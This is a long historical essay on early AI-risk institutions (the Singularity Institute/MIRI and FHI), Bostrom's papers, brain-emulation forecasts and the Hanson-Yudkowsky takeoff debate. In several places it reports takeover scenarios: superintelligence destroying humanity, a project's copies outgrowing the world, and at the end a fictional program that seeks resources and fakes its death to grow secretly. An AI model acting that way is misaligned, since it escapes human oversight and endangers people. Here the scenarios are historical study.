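A common short history is largely right that Yudkowsky founded the institute to speed up AI, but wrong to date its turn to safety to 2005. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of a later Wikipedia article, gives this version.

In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and a leading extropian, asked whether the institute would research the coming Singularity and ways of dealing with it, or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, who signed himself as director, both replied without mentioning danger. "Neither," Yudkowsky wrote. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins added that the futurist John Smart was working on the "other stuff", such as spreading ideas and eventually holding conferences.

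The institute became a tax-exempt charity the following April, and Yudkowsky (2001) told the extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*. In a longer notice to Foresight, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI that would become the first AI beyond the human level. But he also listed Friendly AI among the institute's three subjects of study and said that it was starting to promote the idea to other AI projects.

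American charities state their main purpose on a yearly tax return. Timelines has collected the institute's wording.

| Years | Purpose on the tax return |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and build up a community of researchers |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, support research on it, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
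| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

The first entry is weaker evidence about July 2000 than it looks, because a charity files its return after the year ends. The word "Friendly" probably dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing *Creating Friendly AI*, but that is still four years before the supposed conversion.

In 2004 the institute still wanted to speed up the Singularity. *The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post from April, quotes the institute's website, which described it as a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The next month the institute's new executive director, Emerson (2004), reprinted an answer in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* on why it worked on AI rather than on connecting brains to computers. The institute's reasons were that AI was easier for a small organisation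 to advance and, as Yudkowsky had argued against den Otter, would probably arrive first. It therefore advised anyone who wanted to accelerate the Singularity to accelerate AI, and anyone who wanted to protect the Singularity to work on Friendly AI.

The same bulletin said that the institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until somebody had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. This rule had not been in the institute's early announcements. Tyler Emerson wrote that the theory of seed AI was nearly complete but that "a great deal of work" remained on Friendliness, so the programmers could not yet begin. In April 2001, Yudkowsky had been begging for money to start writing code. The institute's position therefore changed between 2001 and 2004, which fits Yudkowsky's later memory of a decisive realisation in late 2002.

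The 2005 date may come from the institute's public work that year. Its staff gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for an academic book on catastrophes that Bostrom was editing. But the institute kept trying to build AI after that. In 2007 it made Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it helped to pay for OpenCog, his open-source project to write a general AI. Nobody had proved that OpenCog would benefit all of humanity, so the grant is hard to reconcile with the 2004 rule unless the institute thought the program too weak to be dangerous. Goertzel left the post in 2010, after the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

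### The press and the researchers

The institute got its first substantial press coverage in April 2001, when it released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. A notice from the Foresight Institute invited comments on the draft. Timelines dates the separate *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to 14 June, a day before the finished version of the longer *Creating Friendly AI*. Some people date the guidelines to April because the journalist Declan McCullagh called the draft "guidelines".

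The institute modelled the guidelines on Foresight's rules for nanotechnology, which barred machines from copying themselves outside a laboratory and limited the hardware to companies that accepted the rules. The second rule would be hard to apply to AI. A supplier of specialised nanotechnology equipment could refuse a careless customer, but an AI project could buy the same computers as everybody else. Voluntary guidelines would therefore work only on researchers who already took the danger seriously.

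For *Making HAL Your Pal*, an article in *Wired*, McCullagh (2001) asked AI researchers about the draft. A well-known researcher, whom he didn't name, replied, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of a leading AI journal, said that making a machine reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. He gave no reason, and both problems could be hard, with progress on the first not necessarily helping with the second. But Halevy could reasonably have argued that nobody in 2001 knew enough about how an intelligent machine would work to design its goals.

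McCullagh devoted much of the article to Yudkowsky, then 21. He reported Yudkowsky's school test scores and quoted his remark that he "wouldn't be surprised if tomorrow was the Final Dawn" and his old declaration of allegiance to the Singularity rather than to humanity. By then Yudkowsky had spent eight months on a design for an AI that would benefit people, so readers would have had trouble telling whether he sided with humanity or the Singularity.

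Yudkowsky complained about the emphasis the same day in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an e-mail that McCullagh published with his permission. He said that a reader with some knowledge of cognitive science would find nothing in the article to think about. He suggested that it would have helped to include one sentence saying that Friendliness is "what the AI *wants* to do" and not something imposed on it. He admitted that the institute had no code and asked how anyone thought code got written without money. He also said that he worked on AI because he had chosen the actions with the greatest available chance of success, even if that chance was small, and not because he expected to succeed.

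The extropians were nearly as critical. Leitl and Adrian Tymes both said they agreed with the anonymous researcher. Tymes had offered to help program part of the project and had been asked to wait until Yudkowsky had put his notes together. Yudkowsky answered that the work could not start until somebody was available to run it full-time, and that he had been too busy with *Creating Friendly AI*.

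That work was Flare, a programming language designed for a self-modifying AI, which the institute launched in July 2001 under another programmer, Dmitriy Myshkin. According to *Yudkowsky*, the copied Wikipedia article, the institute shelved it within a year, having decided that inventing a language for AI only showed ignorance of the theory. The researchers' demand for running code was therefore a poor guide to what the institute should do next, though they were right that the institute could not show that its ideas worked.

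### From small donations to Silicon Valley

For its first few years the institute was little more than Yudkowsky, the Atkinses and some volunteers. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. He seems to have written it in a different form, as the long series of blog posts he finished in 2009. By the spring of 2004 Emerson was executive director and Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, was in charge of advocacy. Michael Roy Ames, who had told Leitl that relinquishment was suicide, set up a Canadian branch the same year.

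Emerson published the names of everyone who donated in March and April 2004. One supporter had given $7,000 and another $1,200. Two single gifts totalled $400, and five people had promised a total of $280 a month. The institute was trying to raise $10,000, which larger donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky "a subsistence salary". The appeal had brought in $35,000 by October. According to its tax return, the institute had about $32,000 left at the end of the year.

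In February 2005 Emerson and Yudkowsky moved from the Atlanta area to California, where dozens of the institute's supporters already lived. Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal, soon became its most important donor. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched $100,000 in other people's gifts, so the two-month campaign raised nearly six times as much as the 2004 appeal. He also joined the board of advisers. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000 between them, including $125,000 from Thiel. The institute now had more money but relied heavily on a few people. In 2009 it reported that two former employees had stolen $118,803.

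The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. Bailey (2007) counted about 600 people at the second, in San Francisco, in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The institute was now organising the kind of conference that Atkins had been content to leave to Smart in 2000. It ran the Summit until 2012, when it sold the event to Singularity University, a separate organisation. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute.

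The Singularity Institute also tried to win over outsiders. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2011), one of its staff said that two colleagues were trying to get its ideas into academic publications, wherever they might fit, to improve its prestige. The institute's strategic plan, adopted that year, described its purpose as making sure that advanced machine intelligence benefits society. But in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good with donations, explained at length why he did not plan to recommend the institute.

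In January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That spring it told supporters that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, having earlier aimed to speed up the Singularity and to explain it to the public.

### Bostrom's two papers

Bostrom, who had studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with David Pearce, a British philosopher. They wanted an organisation that people of any politics could join, and a form of transhumanism that academics could take seriously. The Association started a peer-reviewed journal, where Bostrom could publish on subjects that few philosophy journals would have considered.

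His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued that superhuman AI might arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. He then estimated how much computing a brain does. For the lower figure he used Moravec's calculation from the retina, which Moravec had by then raised to $10^{14}$ operations per second. For the upper figure, Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each, the rate at which they carry signals and the bits in each signal:

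$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{3}) \times 10^{2} \times 5 \approx 10^{17}.$$

Bostrom estimated that, at the rate computers were improving, the right hardware would exist within about twenty-five years, and perhaps as early as 2004. For the software, he expected researchers to copy the brain's methods of learning as neuroscientists uncovered them, without having to understand intelligence in general. His two hardware figures differ by a factor of a thousand, which steady doubling covers in ten to fifteen years. The software was the main uncertainty, and in a later postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. He wrote almost nothing in the paper about what such a mind might do to people.

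Bostrom took that up in *Existential Risks* (2002), published in the Association's journal. The paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car and a fatal car crash are both personal risks, but only the crash is terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become. Bostrom argued that humanity can't deal with such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. He also argued that any one country will do too little to reduce them, because the benefits are shared with every other country and all later generations. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25 per cent.

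He divided the disasters into four classes:

- In a bang, a sudden catastrophe kills everyone.
- In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into anything beyond humanity.
- In a shriek, posthuman beings do arise but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value.

Most of the scenarios the extropians had argued about fit this scheme. The nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky feared in 1999 is a bang, and it comes first on Bostrom's list, which he ordered roughly by probability. Hanson's world of ruthless competition could end in a whimper. Den Otter's race to upload could end in a shriek. Bostrom wrote that if uploads come before AI, one of them might improve itself so far ahead of the others that its personal preferences shape everything afterwards.

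Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the bangs, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. A superintelligence's makers might give it a goal that leads it to destroy humanity, for instance by turning a subgoal into a supergoal. Bostrom borrowed these terms from Yudkowsky, and his example, a computer made from the solar system, was one Yudkowsky had discussed in 2001. He gave the danger only a short paragraph and did not say how to prevent the mistake. His contribution was to list it alongside nuclear war and asteroids, so that readers could compare it with other dangers without first accepting a theory of seed AI.

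Bostrom's general advice was "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Yudkowsky, den Otter and Leitl had all tried to do this with AI and uploading, but they disagreed about which technology was the protective one, and Bostrom's principle did not settle that. One weakness of his classification is that a comfortable human world that lasts for a billion years without producing posthumans counts as a crunch. A reader who does not share his transhumanism may not see that as a disaster.

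### An institute at Oxford

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, was planning to pay for research on the future at the university. In 2005 Martin gave more than £70 million, then the largest gift in Oxford's history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough for a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, that there was no single turning point in winning Martin over, although FHI legend credits a dinner with Bostrom.

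Tom Ough's account of how FHI worked is the fullest available, but it comes mostly from people who were there and liked the place. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment to him, and the university sent only a brief statement.

Bostrom hired generalists, some of them extropians. Sandberg interviewed in July 2005 and started the following January. Drexler arrived later, as did Toby Ord, a philosopher who went on to help found the effective altruism movement. At first FHI worked chiefly on the ethics of human enhancement rather than on AI, with some funding from the European Union. A workshop there led to a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. Bostrom also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book for which Yudkowsky had written his chapters.

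In the early 2010s, as machine learning improved, FHI wound down most of its work on enhancement. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it. In 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. FHI did turn to AI, but from a different subject than the one the common history wrongly claims the Singularity Institute left in 2005.

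### What each institute could do

Bostrom joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in October 2004, before he had an institute of his own. Sandberg had already written a statement supporting the Singularity Institute, in which he called its research a bold attempt at a problem about the limits of intelligence that the mathematician Stephen Smale had posed for the new century. So the two organisations were not simply rivals, but their working conditions were very different.

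Anyone at the Singularity Institute could publish at once. Yudkowsky put *Creating Friendly AI* on the web without peer review. A university press would have been slower, and might have refused it because he had no degree. He was also free to say that he meant to build a superintelligence, which few academics could have done without embarrassing their departments. But no reviewer made him answer doubts like Halevy's before he published, and researchers could dismiss the result without reading much of it.

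Bostrom wrote for a different audience, philosophers and later governments. He only had to persuade them that superintelligence was possible and might go badly, and did not have to defend a design or attract programmers. This made his papers easier to believe but less useful to anyone who wanted to know what code to write. Yudkowsky's ideas gained from their association with Bostrom. By December 2009 the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, though eight years earlier an anonymous researcher had thought his draft not worth discussing.

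Being part of Oxford gave FHI prestige but also subjected it to the university's rules. The institute's administrators once needed 308 e-mails to get a small grant into its account after both the donor and the university had approved it, and they jokingly made that number a unit of paperwork called the Oxford. During the first wave of Covid-19, a researcher named Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a successful forecasting project to cover the whole world. He had an offer of money, but the expansion never happened. The university could not easily accept the money, partly because it would have paid for outside programmers, whom the Singularity Institute could simply have hired.

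Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". As FHI attracted more money from donors who imposed few conditions, its researchers felt less need to publish in the faculty's journals, and it employed more people who were not philosophers. By then FHI depended on much the same sort of donor as MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation influenced by effective altruism, was FHI's largest funder, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the foundation among the contributors of at least $500,000.

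In late 2020 the university froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI's staff blamed the faculty's hostility. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly one of its senior staff, wrote that the institute had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom's management. In January 2023 a racist e-mail that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996 became public. This hurt the institute's reputation, but it could not have caused the hiring freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier.

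FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty, while the university said only that it regularly considered the best structures for its research. FHI had plenty of interested donors in its last years, but the university decided whether it could spend their money. No university could close MIRI, because it owned its name and bank account.

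## What became of the choice between emulation and designed AI?

By about 2010, most people at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hoped, as Leitl had, that uploads would arrive before AI, but many of them doubted that they would.

FHI began by asking whether emulation was feasible. It held a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, attended by Leitl, Hanson and Merkle. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) combined the workshop's results with an earlier paper to produce a roadmap of the technologies that an emulation would need. The workshop left out ethics and economics, so the roadmap did not address Leitl's question of whether emulation should come first.

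### What the roadmap required

Sandberg and Bostrom divided brain emulation into three parts. Engineers have to preserve a brain, slice it and image every slice. Software then has to trace the cells through the images, find the synapses and work out how each one behaves. Finally, a computer has to run the model. For anything longer than a short run, it also has to simulate a body and its surroundings, since people deprived of sensation seem to lose some of their mental abilities within days.

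In 1994 Hanson had argued that an adequate model of each small part of the brain must exist. Sandberg and Bostrom treated this as an assumption that needed testing, and called it scale separation. A program that imitates an old computer only has to keep track of the bits, because the exact currents in the circuits make no further difference to the result. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. Emulation is infeasible if the brain is like this too.

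The roadmap's scale of detail runs from level 1, which models whole mental functions, to level 11, which models quantum physics. In an informal poll, most participants thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two hoped a lower level would do, and two suspected that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell. For levels 4 to 6, the group wanted scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Each volume element would be only a quarter larger than in Merkle's 1989 plan.

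Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated when a million dollars would buy a fast enough computer. The earlier date in each range is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later date is based on the slower trend for ordinary machines.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | Fast enough for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: neurons that fire | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
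| 5: plus currents and ion channels | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6: plus chemical concentrations | $10^{25}$ | $10^{6}$ | 2044–2087 |
| 10: individual molecules | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | 2111–2201 |

A project with a billion dollars could have its computer 11 years earlier on the first trend and 19 years earlier on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. That fits the billion-dollar budget, which gives 2022 to 2049, better than the million-dollar one. They also seem to have made a mistake at level 4. They allowed $10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to $10^{19}$ and would make the dates about four to six years later.

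These dates cover only the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that automated scanning and image interpretation were much harder to forecast, because few people worked on them and there was little commercial demand. Which part is ready last would also affect how much warning people get. If computing power comes last, the public will see emulations of ever more complex animals and have time to prepare. If the neuroscience comes last, powerful computers will already exist, and a small project might suddenly go from emulating simple animals to emulating humans.

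### Could copies of one team outgrow the world?

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their old argument about takeoff, this time on a blog. They disagreed about whether a single project could improve itself in isolation until it outgrew everybody else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff.

Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and he wanted to use such tools to build better ones. He foresaw the broad features of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ because its output would feed back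 into its own ability to improve much more directly and strongly than the output of Engelbart's team had.

On 22 November Hanson applied the same reasoning to emulation, the kind of AI he said he understood best. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within ten years. There are probably few ways to emulate a brain, so the winner would be hardly more than a year ahead. It would cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude and start selling the emulations' labour, and rivals would learn from information it leaked. Hanson thought a country might come to dominate the world, as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution, but he did not see how anybody could take it over.

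Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, answered the same day. Hanson's groups compete and leak because they consist of different people with different aims. The first successful project could instead scan a few loyal experts and make millions of copies, all starting with the same aims. Shulman also wrote down how fast such a workforce might improve its own software. Let $s$ be the research done so far, $h$ the amount of hardware and $e$ the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on $s$. Then

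$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s).$$

Suppose that $e$ is proportional to $s$ and that $s$ doubles every year. With ten times the hardware, $s$ would double every five weeks, and a government could supply that hardware almost overnight by handing over its server farms. But if $e$ grows only as the square root of $s$, each doubling takes longer than the last. Ten times the hardware would then make every doubling ten times faster, but each would still take longer than the one before. Shulman still had some reason to expect large gains, because on Hanson's own account a few thousand ordinary researchers would still be making good progress when millions of excellent ones became available.

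Yudkowsky added that the project with the cheapest emulations would also do the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. A project that uses an emulation for research gives up the wages it could have earned elsewhere, so the emulation is no cheaper for the project than for a customer. This is correct if the project rents its emulations out. If it keeps them secret, it still gives up the income, but no rival can hire them at any price. Shulman expected secrecy or nationalisation, while Hanson expected sales because the revenue would be too large to resist.

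Shulman and Hanson disagreed even more sharply about war. Shulman argued that self-interest would no longer restrain a state from mistreating outsiders once their labour was worth less than it cost to keep them alive. Hanson said this sounded like a "crazy paranoid rant" and that emulation was no more likely to cause war than any other technology that lowers costs. His 1994 argument had relied on trade and friendship to keep uploads and humans at peace. Shulman had found a weakness in it, but losing the restraint of self-interest would lead to war only if the stronger side had no other reason to hold back.

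Yudkowsky put emulations in the "modified-human family" rather than with AI. He expected them to have the usual human faults and to be hard to improve without driving them insane. He also doubted that anyone could make them a thousand times more efficient without understanding how they worked, and said that a technology able to do so could also make them smarter. The roadmap partly supports Hanson on efficiency. By its figures, emulating a brain at level 4 instead of level 6 cuts the computing power needed by a factor of ten million. An overly detailed first emulation could therefore be made much more efficient, but somebody would still have to find out which details a mind can do without.

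### Yudkowsky hopes for uploads

About a year later Yudkowsky apparently said that he hoped uploads would come before AI. The source is an online comment by someone who attended a workshop after a Singularity Summit. The commenter reported sharing this hope with almost everyone there, including Yudkowsky, Hanson and everyone from the Singularity Institute. The only exceptions were people who were building AI themselves and not working on Friendliness.

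The writer was probably Shulman, because the discussion later suggests using emulations to solve "collective action problems", as he had in 2008. The Summit was probably the one that The New Atlantis (2009) live-blogged on 3 October, which would date the comment to the following months. According to two other accounts, the wish was unanimous. One adds that it seemed to come mainly from fear of a hard takeoff, not optimism about emulation.

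This is consistent with his main objection to den Otter's plan in 1999 and Leitl's in 2002, although it looks like a complete reversal. Both times he argued that AI would arrive before uploading, which he could believe while wishing the order were different.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind much more about AI. In 1999 he gave a superintelligence even odds of being benevolent, whatever goals its programmers started it with, and gave den Otter's plan a 1 per cent chance. By 2009 he and his colleagues thought that an AI built by people who did not understand Friendliness would kill everybody, and such people seemed likely to build one first. Uploading could therefore be risky and still be the better option. He had once preferred AI partly because he could read its source code and knew how its motives worked. That advantage applied to an AI he designed himself, but by 2009 he was comparing uploads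 with the AI that somebody else might build.

### Brain-inspired AI

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom had listed the usefulness of partial results for AI among the benefits of emulation research. If researchers could simulate the brain's small circuits and its rules for learning, they might have a general learning system long before they could emulate a person. After the workshop, this possibility became the main objection to pursuing emulation. One participant wrote that the neuroscience needed for uploads was extremely likely to produce AI that used the brain's methods but had neither a human upbringing nor human emotions. He said his side would gladly accept faithful uploads but could not see how to get them without getting that kind of AI first.

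People who still favoured emulation had several answers. One commenter described how the gap might be short. Suppose researchers emulate a one-gram brain, roughly that of a small rodent, at a thousandth of its normal speed. A human brain weighs over a thousand times as much, so running one at full speed takes about a million times the computing power. If programmers can't make the code more efficient, they must wait about twenty years for better computers, which gives AI researchers ample time to use what they learned from the rodent emulation. If the code is wasteful, as Hanson expected, a military crash programme might reach human emulation within a few years. This scenario shows only that emulation could come first. It relies on the commenter's intuition that the code would have room for improvement, and on a government rushing into the kind of project that Shulman had worried about.

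Another answer was that emulation is nearly all or nothing. An AI designer can skimp on safety and still have a working product, whereas an emulation good enough to work should have motives close to those of the person scanned. This helps once the emulation exists, but the objection was about what other people would do with the unfinished parts. A third reply was that the objectors had not shown that emulation was riskier. They admitted that Friendly AI was extremely hard and might well come too late, so the chance of being overtaken by brain-inspired AI had to be weighed against that, but nobody in the discussion did so.

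Even an upload that began as a faithful copy might not keep its original's values. Running it faster would leave its values unchanged, but making it more intelligent would mean changing a system that nobody understands, and that may change what it wants. Critics pointed out that the altered mind would have no reason to change back, since it would judge by its new values. After many such steps, it might care about nothing its original cared about. Defenders answered that people's values have always changed, and that a large and varied population of uploads could correct individuals who went astray. The first reply is weaker than the critics' argument, because ordinary people change within limits set by a shared biology, which uploads could edit.

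Shulman had proposed in 2008 that earlier versions test each modified copy, to destruction if necessary, and that the project regularly restore its workers from old recordings. This would slow the drift, but the testers might miss a subtle change, and workers restored too often would forget what they had learned. Others hoped that unmodified uploads could use their speed to work out a theory of Friendly AI before anybody altered them. This would require keeping everyone else from using the technology in the meantime, which raised Leitl's problem of enforcement.

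In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated emulation as one of several ways to greater-than-human minds, along with AI, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and networks. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book, summarises two points relevant to the old arguments. A rough calculation suggested that breeding an AI by simulating evolution, the method Leitl feared, would be impractical for another century unless somebody found a more efficient version. Developers might also copy the brain more or less closely, so emulation and AI lie on a continuous range. Bostrom accepted the objection about brain-inspired AI and added that if emulation came first, people would still have to survive the later arrival of AI, and so would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. He thought putting emulation first made sense mainly for somebody very pessimistic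 about how ordinary humans would handle AI.

### The forecasts and the record

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since the roadmap. Neuroscientists have increased the amount of data they can record from living brains about a hundredfold. They have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit flies and are correcting those of young zebrafish. But nobody has yet recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Computer models of the nematode worm reproduce some of its behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the activity of some known circuits.

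In 2000 Leitl thought that simulating the nematode would take ten to fifteen years if a large project began immediately. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed validated emulations of the nematode, the fly and the zebrafish as goals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so progress may have been slow partly because little effort has gone into it.

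Merkle's date for a human wiring diagram, 2009 at the latest, was much too early. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the roadmap's hundred billion human neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human cells are larger and harder to trace. Software can now trace cells, as Merkle had hoped, but developing it took decades and required AI, and people still have to correct the results.

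Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles to emulation were raw computing power and money for scanning facilities. Researchers have since run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors. For models the size of a mammal's brain, the hardware limits are now memory and the connections between chips. Lack of data is a more basic problem, because scientists seldom have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same brain, and they can't reliably deduce from the wiring how the cells behave. The workshop's question about how much detail an emulation needs also remains open.

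Meanwhile, AI has advanced by a method that neither side had planned for. Engineers train a neural network, a program containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, by changing the numbers until its outputs fit a huge collection of examples. The large language models behind today's chatbots are trained this way. In 1999 Yudkowsky had predicted nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI he had in mind arrived by those dates, but he was right that AI would be well ahead of emulation. Den Otter wrongly guessed that uploading and AI would both arrive in about 2020.

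Leitl predicted the kind of AI more accurately than Yudkowsky did. He expected people to produce minds by automated search on abundant hardware, without understanding the result, although he had in mind evolution rather than training. In 1998 Bostrom expected programmers to copy the brain's methods of learning. Neural networks do borrow from the brain in a general way, but the borrowed ideas are decades old and did not come from partial emulations. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, scientists knew little about the wiring of any animal much more complex than a worm. So the objectors of 2010 correctly predicted that something loosely brain-inspired would arrive first, but they were wrong about where it would come from. Holding back brain scanning would probably not have delayed this kind of AI.

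Yudkowsky had counted readable motives as AI's advantage over uploads, but neural networks lack them. They also don't start with human motives, as an upload would. Training on human writing doesn't make up for this. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. Some researchers still hope that AI with a brain-like structure would be easier to align with human values.

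### Four extropians in January 2026

Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI online on 9 January 2026, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Its writer openly sides with the transhumanists against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, even without hating them, because it would have another use for their atoms. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers build "black boxes" whose workings they can't inspect.

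Max More replied that doing without advanced AI is also dangerous, because everyone alive today is dying of old age and AI might prevent it. This was the extropians' original hope. The strength of the argument depends on whether one counts only people alive today or also all the future generations that extinction would prevent. Den Otter and Yudkowsky had disagreed about whom to count in 1999.

Mindplex attributes most of the other arguments to the participants in general. It credits little to Sandberg by name except the remark that he may have invented the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which Yudkowsky said he might have invented himself. Some participants expected language models to help build a "white box", an AI that reasons openly like a scientist. Yudkowsky wanted something similar in 1999, and it was still a hope in 2026. They also preferred several imperfect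 layers of protection to Yudkowsky's demand for a method that works the first time. Layers help when people can survive the failures and repair them, which Yudkowsky denies would be possible with superintelligence. Vita-More observed that the four of them were not aligned either, though they were good people who had known each other for decades.

Nobody in Mindplex's account proposed waiting for uploads. The nearest suggestion was that people might enhance their own brains or merge with AI, and Yudkowsky was sceptical. He wanted an international treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, and he would consider humanity's survival a success even if it meant a conventional war. Like Leitl's 2002 proposals, such a treaty depends on the assumption that a dangerous project needs too much hardware to hide.

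## Did AI risk thinking come from transhumanism, and does its origin count against it?

Critics who call AI safety a transhumanist project may mean that transhumanists thought of the danger first, that they turned it into a field, or that this origin is a reason to distrust the field. Transhumanists were not the first to think of the danger, but it is largely true that they turned it into a field. How much this origin counts against an argument depends on how much the argument relies on trust in the people who made it.

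### Warnings before the extropians

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin among the Machines* that people were creating their own successors. He thought machines were gaining the power to regulate themselves and that humans would in time become the inferior race. He wanted people to destroy every machine immediately. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, put Butler first in a timeline of such arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he wrote under the user name lukeprog (2012).

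Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* that "the dominance of the machine" came nearer as machines grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. Both men mentioned Butler, so the worry had passed from a Victorian satirist to the founders of computing independently of the extropians.

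Transhumanism is also older than the extropians, but not old enough to change this. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces its modern form to Britain after the First World War, where the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal hoped that scientists would take control of human evolution. Both were socialists, and they looked mainly to biology. Computing and AI became important to transhumanists only from the early Cold War.

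Muehlhauser also found early versions of more specific arguments. In the late 1940s John von Neumann reasoned that simple automata can build only simpler ones, but that above a critical level of complexity automata might build ones more capable than themselves. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in everything and lobotomise anyone who resists. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that rival nations would build superhuman machines and have to surrender decisions to them, because limiting a machine's information would make its advice worse. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads through computer networks, seeks resources and fakes its own death to grow in secret.

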